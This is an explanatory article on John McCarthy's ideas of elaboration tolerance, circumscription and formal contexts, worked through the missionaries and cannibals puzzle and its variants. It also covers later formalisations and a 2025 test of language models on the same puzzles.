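# John McCarthy on elaboration tolerance, formal contexts and approximate theories

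## What McCarthy wanted from a representation of common-sense knowledge

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence and spent most of his career at Stanford University. In his approach, which he called logical AI, a program stores its knowledge of the world, its goals and its present situation as sentences in a formal logic. It chooses an action by inferring from those sentences that the action is appropriate.

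McCarthy published three papers on what a representation of common-sense knowledge must allow if a machine is to reach human-level intelligence. *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) is about moving facts between settings that make different assumptions. *Elaboration Tolerance* (1998, with revisions as late as 2003) is about changing a body of facts without rebuilding it. *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* (2000) is about reasoning soundly with concepts that have no exact definition. McCarthy saw all three as answers to one need. He wrote in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006) that robots will have to use the simplest common-sense notions and also cope when someone complicates them.

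### From the advice taker to elaboration tolerance

McCarthy's research programme starts with *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which describes the advice taker, a program he had not yet written. A person would be able to improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", without needing to know much about how it worked or what information it already had. In the worked example, McCarthy is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The 17 premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), a rule for when one can walk somewhere, a rule for when one can drive, and the goal want(at(I, airport)). The advice taker was to deduce that walking to the car and then driving would achieve the goal. It would then deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)) and carry out that action.

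The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told McCarthy in the printed discussion that the idea was half-baked. He asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few that should serve as premises. He also denied that the conclusion followed, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might decide to cancel the flight. McCarthy replied that the example was a device for thinking about kinds of reasoning, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale. He thought that once they were solved there, adding complexity would be easy. His later view on sound deduction was closer to Bar-Hillel's. In 2006 he wrote that logical deduction is insufficient for common sense, and that programs with common sense in the 1959 sense were still lacking.

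McCarthy (1988) introduced the phrase "elaboration tolerance" in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* with the example of a baby who first takes "mother" for a proper name, then for a word for any adult woman, and finally for a relation between two people. In logic, the last step turns a one-argument predicate into a two-argument one. McCarthy wanted languages in which adding a sentence could make that change, and he remarked that none existed yet.

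*Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts*, a draft from June of the same year, treated elaboration tolerance and contexts together. To reify something is to make it an object that the logic can refer to. Instead of storing an axiom p, a database would store holds(p, c), where c names the context in which people ordinarily presume p. When a presumption failed, the reasoner could move to a modified context. Contexts and nonmonotonic reasoning both belonged to what McCarthy called a "bag of tricks" for extending a formalisation beyond the knowledge originally put into it. He then published separately on contexts in 1993 and elaboration tolerance in 1998.

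### When nobody has fixed what counts

Textbooks advise anyone building a formal model to decide first which phenomena it will cover. A statistician chooses a sample space and a logician chooses the predicate and function symbols before formal reasoning begins. An astronomer working with Newton's theory of gravity leaves out the gas that escapes from a comet and the electromagnetic effects of the solar wind. If those effects turn out to matter, a person has to write a new theory. In *A Lot of Concepts*, a glossary of logical AI, McCarthy calls this a bounded informatic situation.

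McCarthy contrasted the bounded informatic situation, where the relevant phenomena are fixed in advance, with the common sense informatic situation, where any fact may prove relevant. *From Here to Human-Level AI* illustrates the latter with an exam question that asks students to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner expects them to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student may propose dropping the barometer off the roof and timing the fall, comparing its shadow with the building's, or offering it to the janitor in exchange for the height. The examiner has to grade all of these answers, and no list of relevant knowledge drawn up beforehand would have covered them.

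MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could reason only about the kinds of things its designers had chosen in advance. These included diseases, symptoms and drugs, but not individual patients or events in time. McCarthy pointed out that a doctor therefore could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died. He argued that success in the common sense informatic situation is the key to human-level AI, and supported this claim with cases like MYCIN rather than with a proof or an experiment.

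### Situations, defaults and circumscription

McCarthy needed a notation for change, and with Patrick Hayes he had introduced one in 1969, the situation calculus. A situation is in principle a snapshot of the whole world at an instant, though a reasoner only ever knows some facts about it. Result(a, s) is the situation after action a is done in situation s. For example, given suitable preconditions,

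Location(block, Result(Move(block, l), s)) = l,

which means that after somebody moves a block to place l, the block is at l. The formula leaves the block's colour open, along with everything else in the world. Writing a separate axiom for each thing that a move does not affect would be endless, and avoiding those axioms is the frame problem. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, discussed a single general law of inertia in their place:

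holds(p, s) ∧ ¬ab(aspect1(p, e, s)) → holds(p, result(e, s)).

Here "ab" stands for "abnormal". A fact p that holds in situation s still holds after event e, unless the combination of p, e and s is abnormal in some way.

To apply the law, a program must assume that nothing abnormal is going on, but ordinary logic does not justify that assumption. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of sentences also follows from any larger set that contains it. Everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic, because people withdraw earlier conclusions when they learn new facts. For example, a carpenter asked to build a bird cage concludes that it should have a top, but drops that conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin.

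McCarthy's own method for it was circumscription, which assumes that a property holds of as few things as the known facts allow. Let A(P) be the known facts about a property P. In its simplest form, the circumscription of P is

A(P) ∧ ∀P′ (A(P′) → ¬(P′ < P)),

where P′ < P means that P′ holds of some but not all of the things P holds of, and of nothing else. (When P holds of just one thing, the smaller P′ holds of nothing.) In words: the facts are true of P, and no strictly smaller property would also satisfy them. Take P to be "prevents the boat from crossing the river". If the facts mention no obstacle, the smallest P is empty, and the reasoner concludes that the boat is usable. If somebody adds that the boat has a leak, and leaks prevent crossing, the smallest P contains the leak and the conclusion goes. The method also copes with obstacles that nobody would think to list, such as a fence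 down the middle of the river. The price is that "something wrong with the boat" has to become a kind of object in the logic.

Circumscription yields conjectures, which can be badly wrong. McCarthy cited Lord Kelvin, who calculated the age of the Earth from its rate of cooling and settled on 20 to 40 million years. Kelvin's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed that the Earth had no sources of heat beyond those he could infer from the science of his day, and nobody yet knew about radioactive decay.

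In the mid-1980s Vladimir Lifschitz and, separately, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott also found a technical fault in minimising abnormality. In the Yale shooting problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. Fred should die, but a program that simply minimises abnormality also allows a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Each story contains an abnormality that the other lacks, so minimising abnormality does not rule out either one. Researchers proposed repairs, but in 1990 McCarthy still did not find them entirely satisfactory.

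### The missionaries and cannibals puzzle

McCarthy tested these ideas on an old river-crossing puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If cannibals ever outnumber missionaries on either bank, the cannibals there will eat the missionaries. How can all six cross?

In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of his 1980 paper on circumscription, McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to an obstinate solver, who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The solver points out that the puzzle, though it mentions no bridge, doesn't rule one out. If bridges are excluded, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. An ordinary solver assumes there is no bridge until someone mentions one. Circumscription reproduces this reasoning. Applied to the puzzle together with common-sense facts about boats and rivers, it yields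 the conclusion that there is no bridge. Adding the sentence "There is a bridge a mile upstream" removes that conclusion without contradicting anything in the puzzle.

Some people had suggested treating the bridge as improbable. McCarthy answered that nobody can assign a probability to the whole odd situation, and that people settle on an interpretation without a bridge before they think of bridges. The second answer seems stronger, though it rests on introspection.

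AI textbooks usually skip all this and start from a representation due to the computer scientist Saul Amarel. Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, wanted to know how the formulation of a problem affects the effort of solving it. He began with named individuals, each on one bank or the other, and moved to mere counts. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, make 128 arrangements. In the compact version a state is three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, and 4 × 4 × 2 gives only 32 states. The rule about eating forbids 12 of them. The start is 331, the goal is 000, and eleven crossings connect them:

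331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

Two cannibals cross first and one rows back, and so on. The sixth crossing is the odd one, because a missionary and a cannibal return together and seem to undo progress. (The first crossing can also take one of each, with the missionary rowing back.)

In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy wrote this representation out in logic and set theory. With m missionaries and c cannibals on the starting bank, a state is acceptable when

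Ok1(m, c) ∧ Ok1(3 − m, 3 − c),

where Ok1(m, c) means that m = 0 or m ≥ c. The possible boatloads are (1,0), (2,0), (0,1), (0,2) and (1,1). If b is 1 when the boat is on the starting bank and 0 when it is not, a boatload (m′, c′) turns the state (m, c, b) into

(m − (2b − 1)m′, c − (2b − 1)c′, 1 − b).

The factor 2b − 1 is 1 on the way out, so the formula subtracts the passengers, and −1 on the way back, so it adds them. If two cannibals cross from state 331, the new state is (3 − 0, 3 − 2, 1 − 1), or 310.

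These definitions are enough to prove that 000 is attainable, but they are hard to change because they contain no facts about rivers, boats or people. Suppose somebody adds that there is an oar on each bank, and that the boat needs one oar to carry one person and two to carry two. A human solver needs only that sentence to see that a cannibal can cross to fetch the other oar. In the formal version, the axioms fix the set of states, so adding a new kind of object requires new axioms. Somebody has to give each state a fourth number, say how many oars go with each boatload, extend the formula for crossings, and rewrite the starting state.

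The expression 3 − m gives the number of missionaries on the far bank only if missionaries never appear, vanish or turn into something else. McCarthy called this assumption a law of conservation of missionaries, and observed that anyone who writes it into the statement of the puzzle has already done part of the solving. If the missionaries convert a cannibal, the subtraction gives the wrong answer. Amarel's representation still suited his purpose, which was efficient search. It made the search efficient by leaving out details that a later change to the puzzle might require.

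### Additions instead of surgery

An elaboration is a change to a stated problem or body of facts, such as the sentence about the oars. Elaboration tolerance is the degree to which a set of facts in a formalism can conveniently be modified for new phenomena or changed circumstances. The best case is an additive elaboration, which is made only by adding sentences. Additive elaboration requires nonmonotonic reasoning, because the solver must conclude that the boat works before anyone mentions oars, and must be able to withdraw that conclusion when the new sentence is added.

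McCarthy used the phrase "education by brain surgery" for changing what a program knows by opening up the program or its database, finding the right places and altering them. Even raising the number of missionaries and cannibals from three to four in Amarel's representation takes a little surgery, because the programmer must know which occurrences of 3 to replace. In an October 1988 draft, *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy set the standard he wanted instead, which was that a person should be able to give a machine new ideas while understanding no more about its internals than people understand about how other people represent knowledge. Most formal languages fall short of this standard without anyone noticing. A mathematician who studies a group lets the variables stand for elements of that one group, and so cannot extend the language to talk about several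 groups. This does the mathematician no harm, because he or she can simply make up another language.

When a bounded system proves too narrow, its designers rebuild it from outside. But, as McCarthy put it, there is no one to redesign a human from the outside, so people have to take in new phenomena with the knowledge they already have. A machine of human ability could not count on being redesigned either, and would have to do the same. This is a good argument that such a machine needs elaboration tolerance, but it does not show that logic is the way to get it. McCarthy did not claim that it did. He expected researchers with other methods to face the same problem, and suggested that perhaps they "just haven't noticed it yet".

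McCarthy asked for more than a solution to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, since a program can solve it by merely printing the eleven crossings. He wanted the program to handle a whole family of variants, using general knowledge about things like rivers and boats that nobody had tailored to the puzzle. His target was a logical language as elaboration tolerant as English combined with its speakers' background knowledge. This standard is demanding but also loose, because psychologists could not yet say what that background knowledge consists of. McCarthy relied on the observation that people agree on what a modified puzzle means and on whether a proposed solution is acceptable.

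McCarthy said plainly that the paper does not reach its target. The situation calculus does better than Amarel's numerical representation because it does not fix the set of situations or objects in advance and lets one add a sentence about oars to the existing ones. But he did not know how to write a version that would tolerate even most of the roughly twenty elaborations he listed. He also left aside translating the puzzle from English into logic, partly because a suitable logical language to translate into did not yet exist.

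## Twenty changes to the puzzle, and the attempts to handle them

McCarthy listed 19 changes to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle in 1998 and added a twentieth in 2003. A few should make no difference. If the boat is a rowboat, or if the travellers wear hats that they can swap, the usual plan still works. But hats still complicate the reasoning. An argument that the plan works has to stay valid when hats are added, even where it relies on default assumptions, and the search for a plan shouldn't waste time on pointless swaps. McCarthy wanted to be able to tell a program to ignore hat-swapping, and to have it then find the plan as easily as it would without the hats.

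### What the changes demand

Six of the changes add conditions on who can cross. In one, there is an oar on each bank. In another, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. In a third, no missionary can row, which makes the puzzle impossible because two missionaries have to be in the boat together at some point. Two more concern the biggest cannibal: in one he fits in the boat only by himself, and in the other he will eat the smallest missionary if the two are ever alone together. In the sixth, added in 2003, anyone who has rowed twice is too tired to row again. The puzzle can still be solved under this last condition, since eleven crossings take eleven turns at rowing, six people have twelve turns between them, and there is a way to share them out. Amarel's three numbers don't distinguish one cannibal from another, so they cannot represent most of these conditions.

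A bridge or an island is easy to add in the situation calculus, and with either one, any number of people can cross. Proving this takes mathematical induction, and McCarthy thought that a good formalism should make the induction obvious.

Changing a number is harder in logic than in English. Adding "there are four missionaries" to axioms that already give three produces a contradiction. McCarthy observed that people instead treat the original puzzle as an object and say "change the numbers to four". With four missionaries and four cannibals, the puzzle has no solution. He also wrote that a boat holding three would let four pairs cross but not five. Joohyung Lee corrected him, and McCarthy noted the mistake in the 2003 version. Lee (2005), in *Automated Reasoning about Actions*, reported an 11-step plan for five pairs and a computer proof that six pairs cannot cross.

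Some changes let a previously fixed property vary. In one, three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him, so whether someone is a missionary depends on the situation. A formal language with missionaries and cannibals as separate built-in types would rule this out, whatever its axioms. Two other changes involve hunger. In one, four pairs can cross if the strongest missionary rows fast enough; in the other, they can cross if the missionaries have food to hand out when a cannibal gets hungrier. McCarthy suspected that making every property depend on the situation from the start would lead to an infinite regress, but admitted that he could not yet formulate the problem.

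Other changes involve actions that overlap or are interrupted. In one, the boat leaks, so someone has to bail while someone rows. In another, the boat may be damaged at any moment and have to go back for repair, which requires splitting a crossing into parts. In a third, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. He has to walk beside the boat while two other missionaries cross in it, because if he went separately, the cannibals would outnumber the missionaries somewhere.

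In another version, two groups are too far apart along the river to interact. McCarthy wanted the work of solving both problems to be the sum of the work for each, plus a small constant, so a program should not spend time considering ways to interleave the two plans. If there are many identical sites, the program should solve one and then need only a fixed amount of extra reasoning to cover the rest.

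### The oars and the walk on water

McCarthy wrote axioms for some of these changes. The central one describes a crossing:

¬Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s)) → Value(Inhabitants(b1), Result(Cross(group, b1, b2), s)) = Value(Inhabitants(b1), s) ∖ group

If nothing is abnormal about the group's crossing from bank b1 to bank b2, then afterwards the people on b1 are those who were there before, minus the group. A matching equation adds the group to b2. The axiom does not distinguish missionaries from cannibals. Another axiom limits the boat:

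Crossable(group, b1, b2, s) → 0 < Card(group) < 3

Card(group) is the number of people in the group, so the boat can't cross empty or with more than two.

For the oars, McCarthy added one sentence about abnormality. With OarsAboard(s) as shorthand for the set of oars in the boat in situation s, it is

Card(group) > Card(OarsAboard(s)) → Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s))

A crossing is abnormal if there are more people in the boat than oars. The program also needs the oars' starting positions and the fact that people can put them in the boat, but these can be added without changing what is already there. Once a cannibal has fetched the second oar, the original plan works, for 13 crossings in all. McCarthy found the rule about oars "a bit ad hoc" because it would not work if the boat were changed to hold three people, since it would then require three oars. Adding a limit of "fewer than four" would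 also have no effect while the stricter limit of "fewer than three" remains.

For Jesus, McCarthy proposed to add

Crossable(group, b1, b2, s) → Crossable(group ∪ {Jesus}, b1, b2, s).

McCarthy thought it was enough to add a sentence saying that any group that can cross can also cross with Jesus, though he called this a cheat because it contains nothing about walking on water. A worse problem is that the addition prevents two ordinary people from crossing together. If they could, they could also cross with Jesus, but the unchanged limit forbids groups of three. Avoiding this requires either rewriting the limit to leave Jesus out of the count, an edit McCarthy had already rejected as brain surgery, or making the limit a default from the beginning.

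### The dishonest cannibal

In the one change that involves probability, a cannibal alone in the boat has a 1/10 chance of stealing it. McCarthy wrote that a program should infer a 0.9 chance of success. That figure is hard to derive, because in Amarel's plan a cannibal rows back alone four times, on the second, fourth, eighth and tenth crossings. If each of these trips carries an independent 1/10 risk, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

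McCarthy also mentioned that a cannibal might be a thief by character, always stealing a boat when alone in it. But that doesn't give 0.9 either, because no single cannibal can make all four solo trips. The one who rows back on the fourth crossing is still on the starting bank at the eighth, so another has to row then. If two cannibals share the solo trips, and each is independently a thief with probability 1/10, the chance of success is 0.81. It is 0.9 only if a single probability applies to them jointly, for instance if the cannibals are either all thieves or all honest.

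The risk also affects which plan is best. A missionary can row back alone on the second and tenth crossings, which leaves only two solo trips for cannibals. This raises the chance of success from 0.66 to 0.81, even with a separate risk on each trip. McCarthy saw two difficulties for a formalism here. It must express probabilities such as the probability of being a thief, and it must treat probabilities as independent by default without letting probability dominate everything else.

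### Same consequences, different puzzles

Tom Costello, who worked with McCarthy, suggested an example with two versions of the puzzle. One contains the sentence "the boat holds two" and the other "the boat holds one fewer than the number of missionaries". With three missionaries, the two versions have the same logical consequences. If there are instead four missionaries and four cannibals, the boat in the first version still holds two and the puzzle is impossible, while in the second it holds three and everyone can cross.

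The logical consequences of a set of facts do not determine the effect of changing those facts. A program that kept only the consequences would lose the information that the boat's size depends on the number of missionaries. But people can't be relying on the exact wording either, since, as McCarthy pointed out, someone who understands the puzzle usually can't quote it and tells it in different words each time. People seem to remember less than the text but more than its consequences, and McCarthy did not try to say what that is.

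This is one reason elaboration tolerance differs from belief revision, the study of how to change a body of beliefs in light of new information. Belief revision researchers had mainly studied the effects of adding or removing a given sentence. McCarthy started with the desired effect and asked what to add or change to get it. The answer may involve changing the language itself, for example by making "is a missionary" depend on the situation. He thought the easy case was a theory built from separate components, where a change just gives one component a new value. Costello's example shows how much the choice of components matters.

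### Programs that handled most of the list

Lifschitz's *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator* (2000) formalised ten of the changes. The Causal Calculator is a planning program that began, according to Texas Action Group's *The Causal Calculator*, as part of Norman McCain's 1997 dissertation. A user writes rules about what actions cause and states how many steps a plan may take. The program turns this into one formula of propositional logic, and a general-purpose solver looks for truth values that make the formula true. Any such set of values amounts to a plan. Lifschitz wrote the part common to all versions once and handled each change by adding sentences to it, which is additive elaboration in McCarthy's sense.

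One of his devices was the action attribute, which *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* credits with making a representation more elaboration tolerant. In Lee's later version, for example, the action of crossing takes only the boat as an argument. The destination and the numbers of passengers are attributes, each declared separately, so an author can add more attributes without rewriting the action.

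Lee also turned the rules of the puzzle into defaults. The boat holds two unless a condition called ab10 is true. To get a boat for three, the user adds that ab10 is true and that the capacity is three, without editing the existing rules. McCarthy's limit of two could not be changed this way. But the user has to know that ab10 is the label on the capacity rule, and McCarthy had wanted people to be able to add facts without knowing how the existing ones are written. The additions can also be long. Lee added eleven laws to represent walking on water, which can be described in one English sentence.

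Lifschitz's version did not allow some simultaneous actions, such as converting a cannibal on one bank while two others cross the river, because both actions change the number of cannibals on the same bank. In Lee's version, each action contributes an amount to the change, and the program adds the amounts. With this method, the Causal Calculator found a nine-step plan for the conversion puzzle and a four-step plan for the bridge, both one step shorter than Lifschitz's.

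Lee's program could also prove that a puzzle has no solution, using a method that McCarthy had described. The method requires a property that the starting situation has, the goal lacks, and no legal crossing can destroy. For four pairs, Lee used this property: either the boat is on the starting bank with at least three missionaries, or it is on the far bank with at most two. The solver then checks that the property meets all three requirements.

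Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, modelled all 19 original changes in TAL-C, a logic of time and action. They borrowed the idea of classes from programming. A boat is a class with its own rules, a rowboat is a subclass that inherits them, and a subclass can add a rule or override one. Jesus belongs to a subclass of missionaries to whom the rule about moving only between connected places does not apply. To make the test harder, they fixed the boat's capacity at two in the basic model and represented people as groups rather than individuals. None of the changes required them to edit the basic description of the domain.

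Their tool, VITAL, found plans for 17 of the 19 changes. The table gives its results next to the times for Lifschitz's ten. Each count of time steps includes one for setup, so the original puzzle's 12 steps are the familiar 11 crossings.

| Puzzle | Time steps | VITAL (seconds) | Causal Calculator (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 1.5 | 17.6 |
| 1. Rowboat | 12 | 1.5 | – |
| 2. Hats | 12 | 6.5 | – |
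| 3. Four of each | unsolvable | – | – |
| 4. Boat holds three | 12 | 2.8 | 18 |
| 5. Oar on each bank | 14 | 2.5 | 44 |
| 6. One of each can row | 14 | 5.2 | 273 |
| 7. Missionaries can't row | unsolvable | – | – |
| 8. Biggest cannibal crosses alone | 16 | 11.3 | 9,746 |
| 9. Biggest cannibal, smallest missionary | 12 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 10. Walking on water | 6 | 1.7 | – |
| 11. Conversion | 12 | 2.3 | 55 |
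| 12. Boat theft | 12 | 1.8 | – |
| 13. Bridge | 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 14. Leak | 12 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 15. Damage | 36 | 5.2 | – |
| 16. Island | 16 | 165.5 | 1,894 |
| 17. Fast rowing | 10 | 3.8 | 7,361 |
| 18. Food | 14 | 24.0 | – |
| 19. Two groups | 12 | 16.6 | – |

The times are weak evidence of which approach is better, because the two programs ran on different machines and Gustafsson and Kvarnström warned that just declaring the objects in a different order could change VITAL's times drastically.

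The score of 17 also depended on a lot of human help. The researchers told VITAL how long each plan should be. They rewrote the starting conditions for each puzzle, so going from three pairs to four meant replacing the 3s with 4s by hand, which is the surgery that McCarthy wanted to avoid. They did not prove in the logic that the two impossible puzzles are impossible. Several changes also needed new instructions for the search as well as new facts. With the oars, for instance, they added a rule that whoever reaches a bank with an oar on it puts the oar in the boat, which a human solver works out without being told.

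The TAL-C version handles the boat theft by attaching a number to the boat and multiplying it by 0.9 whenever a cannibal is alone in it. This builds in the assumption that each trip carries a separate risk, because TAL-C has no means of reasoning about probability.

Researchers did not always formalise the same puzzle. The walking-on-water version takes five steps after setup in Gustafsson and Kvarnström's model, but at least seven in Lee's. McCarthy had remarked that a change may have more than one possible meaning even if a formalism can accept it. He had also relied on people agreeing about what a modified puzzle means, but here two careful formalisations of one short sentence differed.

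### Language models on the same list

All of these systems started from formulas written by people. In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Joohyung Lee (2025) had a large language model write them instead. Given a puzzle in English, the model first chooses a vocabulary of objects, actions and changeable properties, then lists relevant knowledge in English, including unstated common sense such as the fact that crossing moves the boat. Next it translates the list into BC+, a formal language for describing actions, and a separate reasoning program searches for a plan. The model also writes small test questions and uses the program's answers and error messages to revise its work.

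Ishay and Lee tested the system on the original puzzle and 16 of the changes. They left out theft, damage, food and tired rowers, explaining that some changes were too vague or needed probabilities. They also tested language models alone, most of them in May 2024 and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, that September. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none of the 17 puzzles, ChatGPT-4 solved three, and o1-preview solved seven. ChatGPT-4 solved five when it could write and run Python programs, and two more after a person made small repairs. The combined system, with o1-preview as its language model, solved seven without help and the other ten after a person made an average of 3.1 corrections to each formal program. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the scores apply only to models from 2024.

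Without human help, the combined system did no better on this list than o1-preview alone. Its advantage was that people could find and fix its mistakes. Ishay and Lee also gave ChatGPT-4 fifty rounds of correction, which did not help. The comparison is not quite even, because they edited the combined system's programs directly but only told ChatGPT-4 which parts of its answer were wrong.

Many of the errors came from not accounting for the change to the puzzle. When ChatGPT-4 wrote Python, it gave the standard plan for the rowboat, the hats, walking on water and conversion. That plan happens to remain valid in all four cases, although it is longer than necessary in the last two. ChatGPT-4 also reused the standard program for the oars and the bridge, but the program failed on both. The models also had trouble telling solvable puzzles from impossible ones. ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini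 1.0 Ultra offered plans for all three impossible puzzles in the set. o1-preview correctly called all three impossible, but it also called five solvable puzzles impossible, including the one with the oars.

McCarthy wanted a body of formal facts that would remain usable when the puzzle changed. Ishay and Lee's system instead writes a new formal program from the English for every version of the puzzle, so any elaboration tolerance it has comes from the language model's ability to translate. The model translated unreliably in their tests. Across these puzzles and a second set that included Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, 42 errors remained after the model had revised its own work, and 12 of them were omissions of necessary rules. In the fast-rowing puzzle, for example, it left out the rule that makes the cannibals hungry when the strongest missionary is not rowing.

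## Contexts as objects in logic

An axiom about everyday life is usually true only under assumptions that nobody has written down. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy imagined a critic questioning the word "on" in the sentence "The book is on the table". The critic asks how much can lie between the book and the table, how much gravity a spacecraft needs before the word applies, and whether centrifugal force counts. For any axiom someone writes, the critic can usually think of a more general setting in which it fails. Writing very general axioms from the start doesn't solve the problem, because they are too long for ordinary use. People say that the book is on the table without giving the time or specifying which book and which table.

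McCarthy concluded that there is no most general context. He proposed treating each stored sentence p as short for holds(p, C), a notation he used again in his 1988 draft. Narrower and broader contexts would both inherit facts by default, with exceptions in both directions. For example, the rule that birds fly assumes an atmosphere, which a broader context might not. He called all this "unpleasantly vague" and tried to say more in the 1993 paper.

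### Two men called Holmes

McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, wrote ist(c, p) for the statement that proposition p is true in context c. He took the notation from R. V. Guha, who was building contexts into Cyc, a very large hand-written database of common-sense knowledge. Two of McCarthy's examples are

c0: ist(context-of("Sherlock Holmes stories"), "Holmes is a detective")

c0: ist(context-of("U.S. legal history"), "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice").

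The c0 in front is the outer context, in which the program makes both statements. Since each fact about Holmes has its own context, the program does not conclude that one man was both a detective and a judge.

A second notation, value(c, term), gives what a term stands for in a context. For example, the number of Holmes's wives is 0 in the stories, where Holmes is the detective, and 1 in legal history, where he is the judge. The judge's mother had the maiden name Jackson, and this would still be true if everybody forgot it, but the detective's mother has no maiden name because the stories don't give her one. In *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, McCarthy and Buvac (1997) treated ist and value as the theory's two basic relationships.

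McCarthy gave examples of contexts but no definition. Some contexts, such as a small theory about blocks, can be described completely. Others are "rich", like the context of a conversation, where nobody could list everything the participants take for granted. A program can still represent some facts about a rich context.

### Entering and leaving

A reasoner that has ist(c, p) can enter c and write p. If it then infers q, it can leave c and record ist(c, q). This resembles natural deduction, a style of proof in which one assumes c, derives q, and then discharges the assumption by concluding c → q, so McCarthy compared ist(c, p) with c → p.

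A context is only partly like a set of assumptions in natural deduction. It includes assumptions about language, such as whether at(jmc, Stanford) means that McCarthy is regularly at Stanford or that he is there right now. It may also correspond to infinitely many assumptions, only some of which the reasoner knows. And because contexts are objects in the logic, ordinary sentences can relate one context to another, whereas in natural deduction such reasoning is done in commentary outside the logic.

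McCarthy (1989) had given a small example of the difference in earlier notes. Let p be "I am in the office", and let c1 and c2 be contexts for 5 pm and 6 pm. From ist(c1, p) and ist(c2, ¬p), a program might infer that the speaker left between five and six. But from c1 → p and c2 → ¬p, all it learns about c1 and c2 is that they are not both true. (McCarthy called the two implications equivalent to that conclusion, but they are slightly stronger.)

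McCarthy and Buvac showed how to recover ordinary assumptions as a special case. They wrote assuming(c, p) for a context like c that also assumes p. Suppose c contains the rule

have-ticket(x) ∧ clothed(x) → can-fly(x).

Then assuming(c, clothed(x)) contains the shorter rule have-ticket(x) → can-fly(x), and a travel planner can work there without checking whether x is clothed. They did not say how a program should choose its starting context.

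### Lifting a theory of blocks

McCarthy's main worked example starts from a context called above-theory, which describes stacked blocks and leaves out time. For all x, y and z,

on(x, y) → above(x, y)

above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z).

A robot that moves blocks needs a third argument for the situation, because block A may be on block B now but not later. McCarthy kept the simple theory and added lifting rules, which are sentences that relate what is true in one context to what is true in another. Let c be a context that mentions situations. For each situation s, let c1(s) be a context for that situation alone, so that sentences in it need not mention s. The rules in c are, for all x, y, s and p,

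L1: on(x, y, s) ≡ ist(c1(s), on(x, y))

L2: above(x, y, s) ≡ ist(c1(s), above(x, y))

L3: ist(above-theory, p) → ist(c1(s), p).

L1 and L2 translate between the two-argument and three-argument versions. L3 makes everything in above-theory true in every situation. If A is on B in situation S0, the derivation goes like this:

| Step | Context | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | on(A, B, S0) | Given |
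| 2 | c | ist(c1(S0), on(A, B)) | L1 |
| 3 | c1(S0) | on(A, B) | Entering c1(S0) |
| 4 | c | ist(c1(S0), ∀x y (on(x, y) → above(x, y))) | L3 |
| 5 | c1(S0) | ∀x y (on(x, y) → above(x, y)) | Entering c1(S0) |
| 6 | c1(S0) | above(A, B) | Steps 3 and 5 |
| 7 | c | ist(c1(S0), above(A, B)) | Leaving c1(S0) |
| 8 | c | above(A, B, S0) | L2 |

The logic gets difficult at step 4. The variable p in L3 stands for a sentence, and the quantifier "for all p" is outside ist while p is inside it. This is called quantifying into ist, and the computer scientist Mike Genesereth pointed out to McCarthy that the example cannot avoid it. Variables in first-order logic range over objects, so the program has to treat a sentence as an object in step 4 and then use it as a sentence in step 5. McCarthy knew of several notations that permit this but thought they all had disadvantages. He admitted to being "more attached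 to the derivation than to any specific logical system".

Step 4 also has a gap. McCarthy stated the contents of above-theory in c0 but put L3 in c, and no rule in the example gives c access to those contents. In the expanded version, McCarthy and Buvac put the rule in c0, which closes the gap:

ist(above-theory, p) → ist(blocks, ∀s ist(spec-sit(s), p)).

Here blocks and spec-sit(s) are their names for c and c1(s).

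They conceded that writing the three-argument axioms directly would be simpler for such a small theory, and asked the reader to imagine a much larger one. McCarthy (1990), in *Notes on contexts (for CYC)*, had made a similar defence. With contexts, one can write only transitive(above), while the usual alternative mentions the situation in every clause. He thought people could live with that inconvenience in this case and that other cases were much worse, but the notes give no example of one.

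### Filling in what speakers leave out

Lifting a sentence into another context sometimes means supplying something the speaker left implicit. McCarthy and Guha (1990) discussed this in letters, using the example of Fred, who is happy at his graduation. One context needs only happy(Fred), while a more explicit context needs happy(Fred, FredsGraduation). Guha proposed a function that takes a person and a context and returns the missing event. McCarthy suggested instead recording which event the whole context is focused on. Guha replied that this would fail at an alumni gathering where people who graduated in different years describe how they felt at their graduations, because the missing event then depends on the person.

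Guha also noticed a cost. If there is no universal context, somebody has to write a lifting rule for every pair of contexts, or every pair of types of context. McCarthy's 1993 paper has a default rule that saves some of this work:

specializes(c1, c2) ∧ ¬ab1(p, c1, c2) ∧ ist(c1, p) → ist(c2, p).

If c1 is a specialised version of c2, then a sentence p that is true in c1 is also true in c2 unless something is abnormal. A matching rule transfers sentences from c2 to c1. Both rules copy p unchanged, but McCarthy thought the more useful cases were those where the sentence has to change, as in the blocks example.

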